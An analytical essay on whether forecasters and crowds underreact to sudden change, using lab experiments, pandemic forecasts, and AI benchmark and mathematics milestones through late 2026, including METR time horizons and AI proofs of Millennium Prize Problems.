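Forty people at the University of Chicago watched a computer program draw balls in series of ten. The program first drew from a mostly red bin, but before each draw it could switch permanently to a mostly blue one. After each ball, people gave the probability that the switch had happened. They knew the chance of a switch, which ranged from 2% to 20% per draw, and the mix of colors, which ranged from 60/40 to 90/10. They earned more for accurate answers, and after each series they learned whether and when the switch had happened.

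The right reaction to a blue ball varies widely between these settings. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the switch has already happened should raise her estimate to 17% after seeing a blue ball if a switch is rare (2%) and the bins are similar (60/40). If a switch is common (20%) and the bins are very different (90/10), she should raise it to 78%.

People reacted more in the second kind of setting, but not nearly enough. When changes were most common and signals clearest, people should have raised their estimates by 23 points after a typical blue ball, but they raised them by 12. When changes were rarest and signals noisiest, they should have raised them by 6 points, but they raised them by 2. People underreacted in 11 of the 12 settings.

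People made a slightly larger share of the right move in the clear, changeable setting (50%) than in the noisy, stable one (39%). They fell further short in the clear setting only when the gap is measured in points, although points determine whether a forecast reaches a trigger. Massey and Wu also fitted a model to the whole series of answers, which shows a clearer pattern. People treated a ball that favored one bin by 9 to 1 as if it favored that bin by only about 5.6 to 1, and a ball that favored it by 1.5 to 1 as if it did so by about 2.1 to 1.

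Massey and Wu call this "system neglect". People look at the signal and pay too little attention to the system that produced it. Experience helped a little early on, but the neglect lasted through all 18 series. It appeared again in two further experiments, one designed to rule out simple error as the explanation.

AI often resembles the setting with clear signals and frequent changes. Models have improved abruptly many times, and some evidence is hard to misread, such as a computer-checked proof of something no earlier model could prove. Going by the experiment, forecasters should underreact most in this setting. A rise of a few points on a benchmark is weaker evidence, like a ball from the 60/40 bins, and forecasters may well overreact to it. Real forecasters also have to guess how often AI changes abruptly, whereas Massey and Wu told their subjects the exact chance of a switch.

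### Do small steps cost time?

Good forecasters seem to update in small steps, which could make this worse. In forecasting tournaments on world politics, Atanasov and colleagues (2020) found that people who updated often and in small steps were more accurate than those who made large, infrequent changes.

Tournament scoring rewards cautious updating. Suppose that one dramatic report in ten turns out to be right, and that a cautious forecaster goes to 20% after each report while a bold one goes to 80%. The cautious forecaster's Brier score averages 0.10 and the bold one's averages 0.58, where lower is better. But the cautious forecaster is still at 20% on the report that is right. In a tournament that is only one bad score among ten, but for a regulator it may be the only case that matters.

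Small steps don't have to be slow, however. Someone who never moves more than 10 points at a time can get from 10% to 50% in four revisions. That takes four days if she revises daily, which is fast enough for most policies, but four months if she revises monthly. So small steps are dangerous mainly when people copy them without also revising often, and on PredictionBook, at least, few people updated often.

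### Two outbreaks

The early spread of COVID-19 provides a rare public record of skilled forecasters facing sudden change. In late January 2020, when the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 2,798 cases, Good Judgment Open (2020) asked how many the WHO would have reported by March 20. Superforecasters answering the same question gave a 3% chance to more than 200,000 cases on February 20 and saw no reason to revise this two weeks later, according to *It's the ignorance, stupid*, a blog post from the Winton Centre, Cambridge University's center for risk communication.

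A first-hand record supports that account. On March 13, Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), a series from a political risk consultancy, reported that superforecasters gave an 86% probability to a total of between 100,000 and 200,000 COVID-19 cases, down from a peak of 96% in early March. The probability of more than 200,000 was at most 4% at that peak and had "surged to 13%" after the WHO declared a pandemic. The total passed 200,000 by March 19.

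The superforecasters' forecast moved in the right direction, but late. On March 12 the WHO's count was 125,288, so it had to grow by about 6% a day to reach 200,000 by the deadline. It grew by nearly 7% a day or more. The superforecasters had the daily counts, so they weren't waiting for secret information. A trigger set at a 10% probability would have gone off by March 13, with about six days left, but one set at 50% would not have.

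This doesn't prove that they updated badly. Events with a 3% chance do happen, and early in the outbreak nobody knew how well other countries would contain the virus. Someone also chose this question as an example because the forecast went wrong, so it can't show how well superforecasters usually do. Still, the forecasters seem to have raised their estimate too little after a clear sign of change, as one would expect from Massey and Wu's results.

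Specialists did no better that week. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* examines the fifth of the surveys by McAndrew, Reich and colleagues, which 18 modelers of infectious disease completed on March 16 and 17. Their combined forecast gave an 80% chance that the United States would report between 7,061 and 24,180 cases by March 22. The count was 33,404. For March 29 the range was 10,500 to 81,500, and the count was 139,061. The survey was less than a week old when the count exceeded its first range, so the main problem was that the experts had underestimated the growth, rather than the wait for the next round.

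The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who pioneered research on superforecasters, argues that they did well later in the COVID-19 pandemic. Penn Today's *Superforecasters are making eerily accurate predictions about COVID-19* quotes him as saying that the experts had been "really good at warning us about the fundamental danger" but may have been less nimble in adapting as the crisis developed. If he is right, a regulator might want specialists to identify what could go wrong and superforecasters to track it once it has begun. Superforecasters would then be less useful for the earliest warning.

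Question writers can also anchor on recent numbers. Good Judgment Open launched *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) on February 21, when the latest count was about 2,000 deaths, and asked for the total by June 1. The highest answer available was "More than 5,500". The count passed that on March 15, eleven weeks before the deadline. A forecaster who expected hundreds of thousands of deaths would have had to choose the same answer as one who expected 6,000. An AI question has the same problem if its highest option is only slightly above today's best score.

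Two years later, forecasts on Metaculus's mpox questions showed similar signs of anchoring. Most forecasters underestimated the size of the outbreak, and the value each thought most likely tended to follow the latest reported count. The crowd still beat three simple statistical models two to eight weeks ahead, but one week ahead it lost to a model that assumed no trend from the latest count.

Crowd forecasts may move slowly partly because they include old entries that people haven't updated. A week before the deadline for the question on Canada, the crowd gave a 10% chance that the total would be 38 cases or fewer, although the country had already reported 260 and a running total can't normally fall. McAndrew and colleagues suspect that the platform's logarithmic scale led people to enter wider ranges than they intended. But they also weighted every forecaster equally in their analysis, so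 old entries would have counted for more than under Metaculus' own rule.

The crowd also forecast whether the WHO would declare mpox an international emergency before 2023. It did so on July 23, 2022. The median forecast was 39% three weeks before the declaration, 39% two weeks before, and 40% one week before. Perhaps forecasters were slow to respond to the rising case counts, or perhaps the decision was that uncertain until the WHO made it. A warning triggered at 50% would still have been off a week before the declaration, while one triggered at 35% would have been on for weeks without showing that the declaration was getting close.

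## How have crowd forecasts done on AI milestones?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on hard tests, and recent panels made the same mistake as forecasters in 2022. There are exceptions, including a volunteer survey whose forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. But much of this record consists of forecasts that people made once and never revised, which test only their foresight. Measuring how quickly people respond to news requires forecasts that they revised over time.

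### The 2022 tournament

The best-known one-off test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions have now resolved. Four of them concerned what AI systems could do, and both groups gave low probabilities to what happened:

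| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'. They weren't independent, because better language models raised every score, so this is closer to one large surprise than to four. The superforecasters were still clearly further off than the experts.

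Neither group was generally pessimistic about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts did much better. Weak evidence suggests that it beat the no-change formula, but it didn't beat the trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, anyone proposing to pay for a crowd forecast of a benchmark should have to show that it beats a trend line, which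 costs almost nothing and updates as soon as a new score appears.

The tournament is also relevant to Abaluck's idea of testing AI evaluators on frequent, minor events before trusting their forecasts of disasters. People's short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so picking the most accurate forecasters would not have settled whether that risk was large or small.

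### A threshold that AI had already reached

In a 2025 study of biological risk, also by the Forecasting Research Institute, most experts thought AI would not match a team of expert virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until about 2030. AI had already done so by the time the results came out. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes both superforecasters and biology experts as "drastically underestimating" how much AI could help.

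The experts were off by five years about something that had already happened, so their error was mostly about the present. They seem to have misjudged how good existing models were, perhaps because few of them had tried the newest ones on their own work. This is easier to fix than poor foresight, because a regulator can have somebody run the test and tell the forecasters the score before they answer.

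### What a panel changed in nine months

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month, usually with new questions. In its eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, it repeated a question from the summer of 2025 for the first time. Panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

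The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the participants, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% raised theirs by more than a point, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

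The 74% who moved by no more than a point are weak evidence of lag. One point on this scale is the difference between credit cards and electricity, so a person could change her mind a good deal and still count as staying put. No one knows how far nine months of news should have moved a forecast about 2040, either. The 11% who moved down by more than a point may be more interesting, because they did so during a period of fast progress and had seen the same public news as the 15% who moved up.

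### METR's time horizon

The same wave included a question with a much clearer benchmark, METR's "time horizon". This is the length of task an AI model can complete with a given reliability, where length means the hours a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. METR gives a model over a hundred software tasks, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. A model with an 80% horizon of two hours would probably succeed four times in five on a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

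When the survey opened, the highest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the highest figure by the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was 18 minutes short of the experts' median forecast, with more than seven months of the year left.

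It is possible to estimate what a forecaster could have said from public data. If the horizon doubles every d days, then over the 255 days from the start of the survey to the end of the year it grows to

1.5 × 2^(255/d) hours

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time, d. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically and about 135 days in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 89 days since 2024. These figures are for the 50% horizon, but METR finds that the 80% horizon follows a very similar trend.

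| Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 210 days (historical) | 3.5 hours |
| 135 days (2025, as of August) | 5.6 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 10.9 hours |

The experts and superforecasters therefore answered almost exactly as if the old rate still held, three months after METR had published evidence of a much faster one. This is probably the clearest case of underreaction to public evidence in the record of AI forecasts. The 89-day figure rested on a small number of models, so a careful forecaster could have doubted it, but giving the old and new rates equal weight would have led to a forecast of about six hours.

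The longer-range forecasts are stranger, because the experts' answers imply that progress will slow sharply. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Even at the historical rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours would grow to eight hours in September 2027. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours during 2030 would mean only about one and a quarter doublings in at least three years. Some panelists may have expected such a slowdown, but it seems more likely that many answered the two questions separately and that 2030 felt soon to them. Superforecasters said 2028, which is closer to the trend.

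The measurements are delayed too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says evaluations usually take at least one or two weeks and that METR skips some important releases. As of August 2026, the newest result on the page was still the one for Mythos from May, and METR warned there that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If METR publishes no higher figure by December 31, the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours will look very accurate, even though much stronger models have come out since May. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

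There is some dispute about what the horizon means. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolated horizons are more than 30 times as long as those OpenAI and Google see in their own work. If he is right, the panelists underestimated a benchmark without underestimating how useful AI would be. Their forecast was still too low, because they were asked about the benchmark.

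Some individuals revise much faster than the panel did. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast she made on January 14, when the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error. By March 5, seven weeks after her forecast, she had said publicly that it was wrong, and her new guess was over 100 hours, more than four times her original median. She works at METR and follows these numbers closely, unlike most people in a large crowd.

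### The Olympiad gold medal

Forecasters revised their estimates on the Olympiad question for years. In February 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) described a disagreement between the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano had first thought 2025 was out of reach, but within a week he changed his mind without any AI news, by reading old problems and checking how many points a gold medal needs.

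Someone then turned the bet into Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. In July 2024, when Google DeepMind announced that its systems had performed at silver-medal level, the price jumped by about 30 points. A second market asked only about the 2025 contest and required a result within a month of it. The prices over the following year look like this:

| Date | Gold on any Olympiad by the end of 2025 | Gold at the 2025 Olympiad |
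|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 83% | |
| Spring 2025 | 82% | 69% to 77% |
| May 24, 2025 | | 51% |
| July 1, 2025 | | 44% |
| July 12, 2025 | 45% | |

The January figure comes from a side market, Manifold's *Will the "AI get gold on any IMO …" market resolve YES*. The second column comes from Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*. A week after the last of these prices, OpenAI announced a gold-level score, and the market jumped to 93%.

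The crowd gave a good early warning but then withdrew it. A regulator with a 50% trigger would have had an alarm in January, six months ahead, and lost it shortly before the event. The problem was that earlier drop, since the crowd clearly reacted quickly to the announcement, though the prices are too far apart in time to show whether the final jump took minutes or hours.

The forecast's fall beforehand looks like a reasonable response to the public evidence. In the spring, traders on Manifold discussed a finding that leading language models scored below 5% on the US Olympiad, which also requires complete proofs. Others there noted that DeepMind's silver-medal system couldn't solve combinatorics problems and had needed up to three days for some problems, while human contestants get four and a half hours for three. Just before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math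 capabilities* said it was "entirely possible" that there would be no improvement on 2024. The models that won gold were unreleased, and only their developers knew how good they were.

Within weeks of the result below 5%, Google's Gemini 2.5 scored about 25% on the same test. This was public evidence of fast progress, and a sharper forecaster might have given it more weight, but the price kept falling. Still, it is easy to pick out the right clue afterward, and traders also had to consider whether a company would enter the contest at all. On balance, traders mainly lacked evidence, though they may also have underreacted a little.

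Other forecasts of the same event are harder to interpret because of their resolution criteria. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* was July 2026 in October 2024 and was still in 2026 the following March. The gold medals of July 2025 didn't count because the winning models weren't open-source. Polymarket's contract relied on two prize organizations to confirm a winner. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* lists the contract's trades, with $1 million in volume and 929 traders. Near the end, people were buying "yes" for a tenth of a cent, so a regulator who watched only that price would have concluded that AI had failed.

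A related Metaculus question did resolve. In September 2022, a user of the site asked when an AI would win gold in the equivalent programming contest (qumeric, 2022, *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*). The question resolved to February 3, 2025, and the median of about 40 forecasters was November 28, 2025. That median gave no warning that the event was imminent. The forecasters hadn't necessarily ignored anything, though, because a correct forecast of a sudden event can also have a median ten months away.

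### The evidence in forecasters' favor

The website AI Digest asked its readers around the end of 2024 to forecast AI progress in 2025. There were 421 forecasters, mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
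|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

This is a good record for a year in which scores rose so much, but some of the rise was already public when many of the forecasters answered. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard, 275 answered after that, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The forecasters were also unusually confident that progress would be fast, so a fast year favored their forecasts. Among them, however, people who expected human-level machines by 2030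 did no better than those who expected them later.

Forecasters did worse on questions about danger and money. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in four areas. OpenAI dropped one area from its framework and raised its ratings in the other three. The median forecasts had been 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An alert set to go off at 50% would have caught the first two increases but missed the third, which matters most for a catastrophe. Many forecasters had argued that a model wouldn't invent truly new threats. But a model could also reach the higher rating by giving useful help to people with basic training, and OpenAI raised the rating on that basis.

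The median forecast for the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on months-old data. Epoch AI calculates that the true starting figure was about $6.4 billion. Even if forecasters had known that and tripled it, which was at the high end of their reasoning, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion. The error therefore came partly from the outdated figure and partly from unexpectedly fast growth.

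After another analysis described Metaculus's performance on yes-or-no AI questions as "near chance", Metaculus reviewed all 152 AI questions that had resolved by early 2023. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the community prediction had an average Brier score of 0.207 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for somebody who always says 50%. A small gap doesn't necessarily mean poor forecasting, because even a perfect forecaster can expect only 0.24 when the right probability is 40%. In a simulation that assumed the community prediction was perfectly calibrated, it scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The community did better on the 88 questions with numerical answers, with an error of 0.096 compared with 0.172 for someone who considered every value in the range equally likely.

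The defense successfully answers the criticism it was meant to address. But a good average score is only a weak sign that a crowd can give early warning, because a crowd that ignores all evidence can also get a good score, just as it can pass Augenblick and Rabin's test.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published a less favorable review of a set of AI questions it had paid for on Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved. The forecasts narrowly beat chance and were less accurate than the site's numerical forecasts in general, despite prize money. Adding forecasters didn't improve accuracy, at least between 25 and 100 people per question.

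### Do the errors point the same way?

Crowd forecasts usually underestimate progress on AI benchmarks. The forecasts in the 2022 tournament were too low, and Open Philanthropy's review also found that Metaculus users had underestimated benchmark progress. In the AI Digest survey, four of the five results were above the median forecast, although two of those four forecasts were almost exactly right.

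The pattern doesn't hold for other kinds of question. In Open Philanthropy's review, Metaculus users overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers, but showed no bias across all the questions combined. An earlier review, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, found weak evidence that the site's users had overestimated AI progress. AI Digest's forecasters predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

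People who expect explosive progress have made the opposite error on benchmarks as well. Greenblatt had thought there were fairly good arguments for a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. In the replies, a reader called this strong evidence against AI 2027, a widely read scenario whose fastest curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. The reader was right about 2025, but the 80% horizon then doubled about every 95 days to reach 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, so progress was months rather than years behind the curve. METR changed its set of tasks in between, so the comparison is rough.

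A regulator therefore can't correct crowd forecasts by adding a fixed amount to each one. Adding 20 points would have corrected the Cybench forecast, which was 20 points too low, but it would have worsened the SWE-bench Verified forecast, which was already 7 points too high.

The errors show little sign of shrinking. In LEAP's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast, within weeks of the survey closing. The jump is less dramatic than it looks, because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and a reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved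 three between them.

The comparison over time is imperfect because the 2022 forecasts looked two or three years ahead, while the 2025 forecasts looked one year ahead and should have been easier. AI Digest's questions for 2026 will give a cleaner comparison with 2025, but nobody can score them fully until the year is over. Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, and her January forecast for 2026 lasted seven weeks.

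## What did forecasts say before AI settled Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis?

In the fall of 2026, AI settled Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis less than eleven weeks apart. Both are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven before. A year earlier, forecasters had expected to wait about six years for the next solution and more than thirty for the Riemann hypothesis. They revised their forecasts too little as public evidence came in, but nobody outside the companies could have known that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was only weeks away.

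### September and November 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the prize problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. On September 8, OpenAI announced a proof that it doesn't. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account. On September 1, OpenAI's researchers heard rumors that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, so they set AI agents using an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. The agents solved Navier–Stokes on September 5, about 88 hours after the first one started, and took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

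OpenAI later traced the rumor to Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, with a lot of help from AI, and had a breakthrough on August 15.

The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, have real part 1/2. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, summarizes Alpöge's own timeline, which runs from a result OpenAI announced on October 6 to November 16, when Alpöge and Claude had a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. Alpöge announced the proof on November 20. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library independently verified it the next day.

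### Two Metaculus questions about Riemann

The Riemann forecasts from before the proof come from two Metaculus questions. One is a group question about the individual Millennium Prize Problems. In November 2025, it had 21 forecasters, whose median for Riemann was December 2059. The page for another question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, by the Metaculus user isinlor (2020), listed the group's forecasts.

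Mowshowitz gives forecasts of the 2040s for July 2026 and about 2035 for just before the announcement. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) links the 2035 estimate to an older question about Riemann alone. Metaculus' 2021 essay *Riemann Hypothesis* gives that question's median at the time as 2067. The 2059 figure therefore doesn't belong in the same series, and the apparent shift of ten years or more toward an earlier date between November 2025 and July 2026 may only reflect a difference between two groups of forecasters. The move from the 2040s to 2035, however, is a real revision.

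The essay compared the 2067 median with two simple base rates. One assumed that effort on the problem had grown by 2% a year since 1859, which gave a median of 2056. The other used the record of the Millennium problems, one of which had been solved out of seven in 21 years, to get a chance of about 1.3% per problem per year and a median of 2073. Neither estimate accounted for AI.

### Forecasts for any Millennium problem

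Forecasters expected some Millennium problem to be solved much sooner. In November 2025, the median forecast of 61 people on Metaculus put the next solution in September 2031, with a 25% chance that it would come before October 2028. If the monthly chance had been constant, that median would imply about a 9% chance of a solution by September 8, 2026. On isinlor's question, 230 forecasters gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next one. Experts on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance of an AI-assisted solution by 2040, which is roughly 6% a year if the annual chance is constant over fifteen years.

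The most accurate forecast was for Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which stood at 58% with 182 forecasters. It had closed to new entries by January 2025, so it could no longer change. The later forecast by 61 people was below 25% for nearly the same event.

The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) moved in the wrong direction, from December 2033 in January 2025 to December 2035 in June 2026. A median can move later by a month every month while nothing happens, but this one moved 24 months later in 17 months, during a period that included the Olympiad gold medals. The question never had more than about 20 forecasters, so a few people joining or leaving could explain the difference.

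Manifold's prices were even noisier. Two of its markets, each with about 50 traders, were titled *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* On the same day in July 2025, the probability of a solution between 2025 and 2029 was 31% in one and 55% in the other. The market at 55% allowed dates up to 2100, while the other stopped at 2050. The longer range should have made its price lower, if anything.

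Traders in Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave a proof a 14% to 25% chance in late 2025 and early 2026. There were no more than 20 of them, and they correctly thought that a human and an AI working together were most likely to succeed. Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* was at 3% in April 2026. The proof came from Anthropic, so the low probability was right, but a regulator who took it as a sign that no proof was coming would have been wrong.

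### Criteria that neither proof may meet

Some of these questions may take years to resolve, or may never count the 2026 proofs. The Metaculus question about an AI "operating independently" also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, and the Manifold market on Riemann by 2028 requires publication in a prestigious one. Alpöge guided Claude to the right setting before Claude began to outpace him, so their proof probably fails the independence condition. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge had not yet shared a formal paper. It seems unlikely that a referee would read a proof that long.

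The Clay Institute is even slower, because its rules require a solution to have been in print for two years before the institute considers it. A contract that depended on the prize therefore couldn't pay out on either problem before late 2028. On September 11 the institute described Navier–Stokes as "apparently" settled, and in late November it still listed both problems as "active".

A forecaster who expected a proof soon could therefore have had good reason to enter a late date, but this explains little of the 2035 median for Riemann. Even if forecasters allowed three years for publication, they expected the proof itself around 2032.

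### How far the public evidence should have moved the forecast

In August, staff at Anthropic asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reported that Claude couldn't resolve it but had proved something new about the zeta function. Scientific American covered the result under the headline *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* and noted that Claude had quickly given up on the hypothesis. Forecasters now knew that AI could do original work in this field, but also that a current model had tried the hypothesis and failed, so it was reasonable to leave the forecast in the 2040s.

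The Navier–Stokes result was much stronger evidence. Forecasters had given it perhaps a one in ten chance of happening by that date, and the agents had solved the problem in less than four days. There were still two reasons for caution about Riemann. OpenAI had its agents try every open Millennium problem and announced a solution to only one, so the same model had presumably failed on Riemann. Traders had also expected Navier–Stokes to be the easiest of the six. In February 2026, Manifold's *Which Millenium Problems will be among the last 3 to be solved?* had Navier–Stokes at 17% and Riemann at 58%, though with only ten traders.

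On October 6, OpenAI released a batch of results. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) counts 377 results, and Häggström counts 722 manuscripts. They included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The full hypothesis puts them all on the strip's center line, while the weaker version only keeps them a fixed distance from the edges. In 2021 nobody could prove even the weaker version. The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman told Quanta Magazine that the proof was "the most significant AI-for-math achievement so far, by quite a margin".

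The way the proof worked should also have mattered to forecasters. The quasi-Riemann proof needed no new concepts but combined well-known ideas in a surprising way, and an AI system can try such combinations over and over. The 2021 Metaculus essay had argued that settling Riemann would almost certainly require a new kind of approach, and that there was therefore no particular reason to expect a solution soon.

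A simple calculation shows how far such evidence could move a forecast date. Suppose a forecaster in July 2026 thinks the Riemann hypothesis has a 50% chance of being settled each year if AI is on a fast track, and a 3% chance if it isn't. She gives the fast track a probability of 10%, which puts her median date in late 2045, in line with Metaculus at the time. She later judges that the August result was equally likely either way. She judges the Navier–Stokes result to be five times as likely on the fast track as off it, and the October results to be five times as likely too.

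| After | Chance of the fast track | Proof within six weeks | Proof within a year | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 10% | 1% | 8% | Late 2045 |
| Navier–Stokes (September 8) | 36% | 3% | 20% | Early 2035 |
| OpenAI's batch (October 6) | 74% | 6% | 38% | Spring 2028 |

The factors of five and the two rates are guesses. With these numbers, the Metaculus median in November was about where it should have been after Navier–Stokes alone, as if forecasters had taken in September's news but not October's. If she thinks the October results were only twice as likely on the fast track, her median still comes forward to late 2029, so 2035 looks late even on a cautious reading.

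Some of that slowness probably came from stale forecasts, so Mowshowitz assumes forecasters' real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035. He doesn't think it was anywhere near 2026.

Well-informed individuals didn't expect the Riemann proof either. Häggström had called October 6 arguably the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics, and he writes that the Riemann proof was still a huge surprise to most people. He also notes that in the fall of 2026, about a month before the announcement, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050. Claude gave a probability of 0.05% for a 40-day window. Perhaps they were all anchored on the problem's reputation, since it had gone unsolved for over 160 years. The few dozen hobbyists who forecast 2035 are hard to blame, since Tao's date was 15 years later than theirs.

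The table also shows that a median date is a poor warning signal. In this example, a forecaster with a median of 2035 also gives a 20% chance of a proof within a year. A regulator who read only the median would have thought she had eight years. If she had set an alarm to go off when the one-year probability reached 10%, it would have gone off on September 8, ten weeks before the Riemann announcement.

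### What only the companies knew

Even after October 6, the forecaster in the example gives only a 6% chance that a proof will arrive within six weeks, though one did arrive in that time. To do much better, she would have needed to know what was going on inside Anthropic.

Even there, the warning would have been short. The Riemann effort took 41 days by Alpöge's timeline, and the finished proof stayed private for another four. He writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, so he may not have known for long that they would succeed. On Navier–Stokes, Alpöge and Buckmaster had their breakthrough 24 days before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's researchers had a solution for only three days before they announced it, and a week earlier they hadn't started.

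Of the companies' secrets, the quality of their unreleased models would probably have been the most useful to forecasters. OpenAI says it launched its effort partly because of a "step change" in its internal model's performance, but outsiders could see only released models. For Navier–Stokes, some of the evidence was available to outsiders, because Buckmaster and Alpöge mainly used a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when they worked with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A mathematician with the right skills and a subscription could have found out how much such tools helped on similar hard problems, but few forecasters have the mathematical training and a year to spend on the work.

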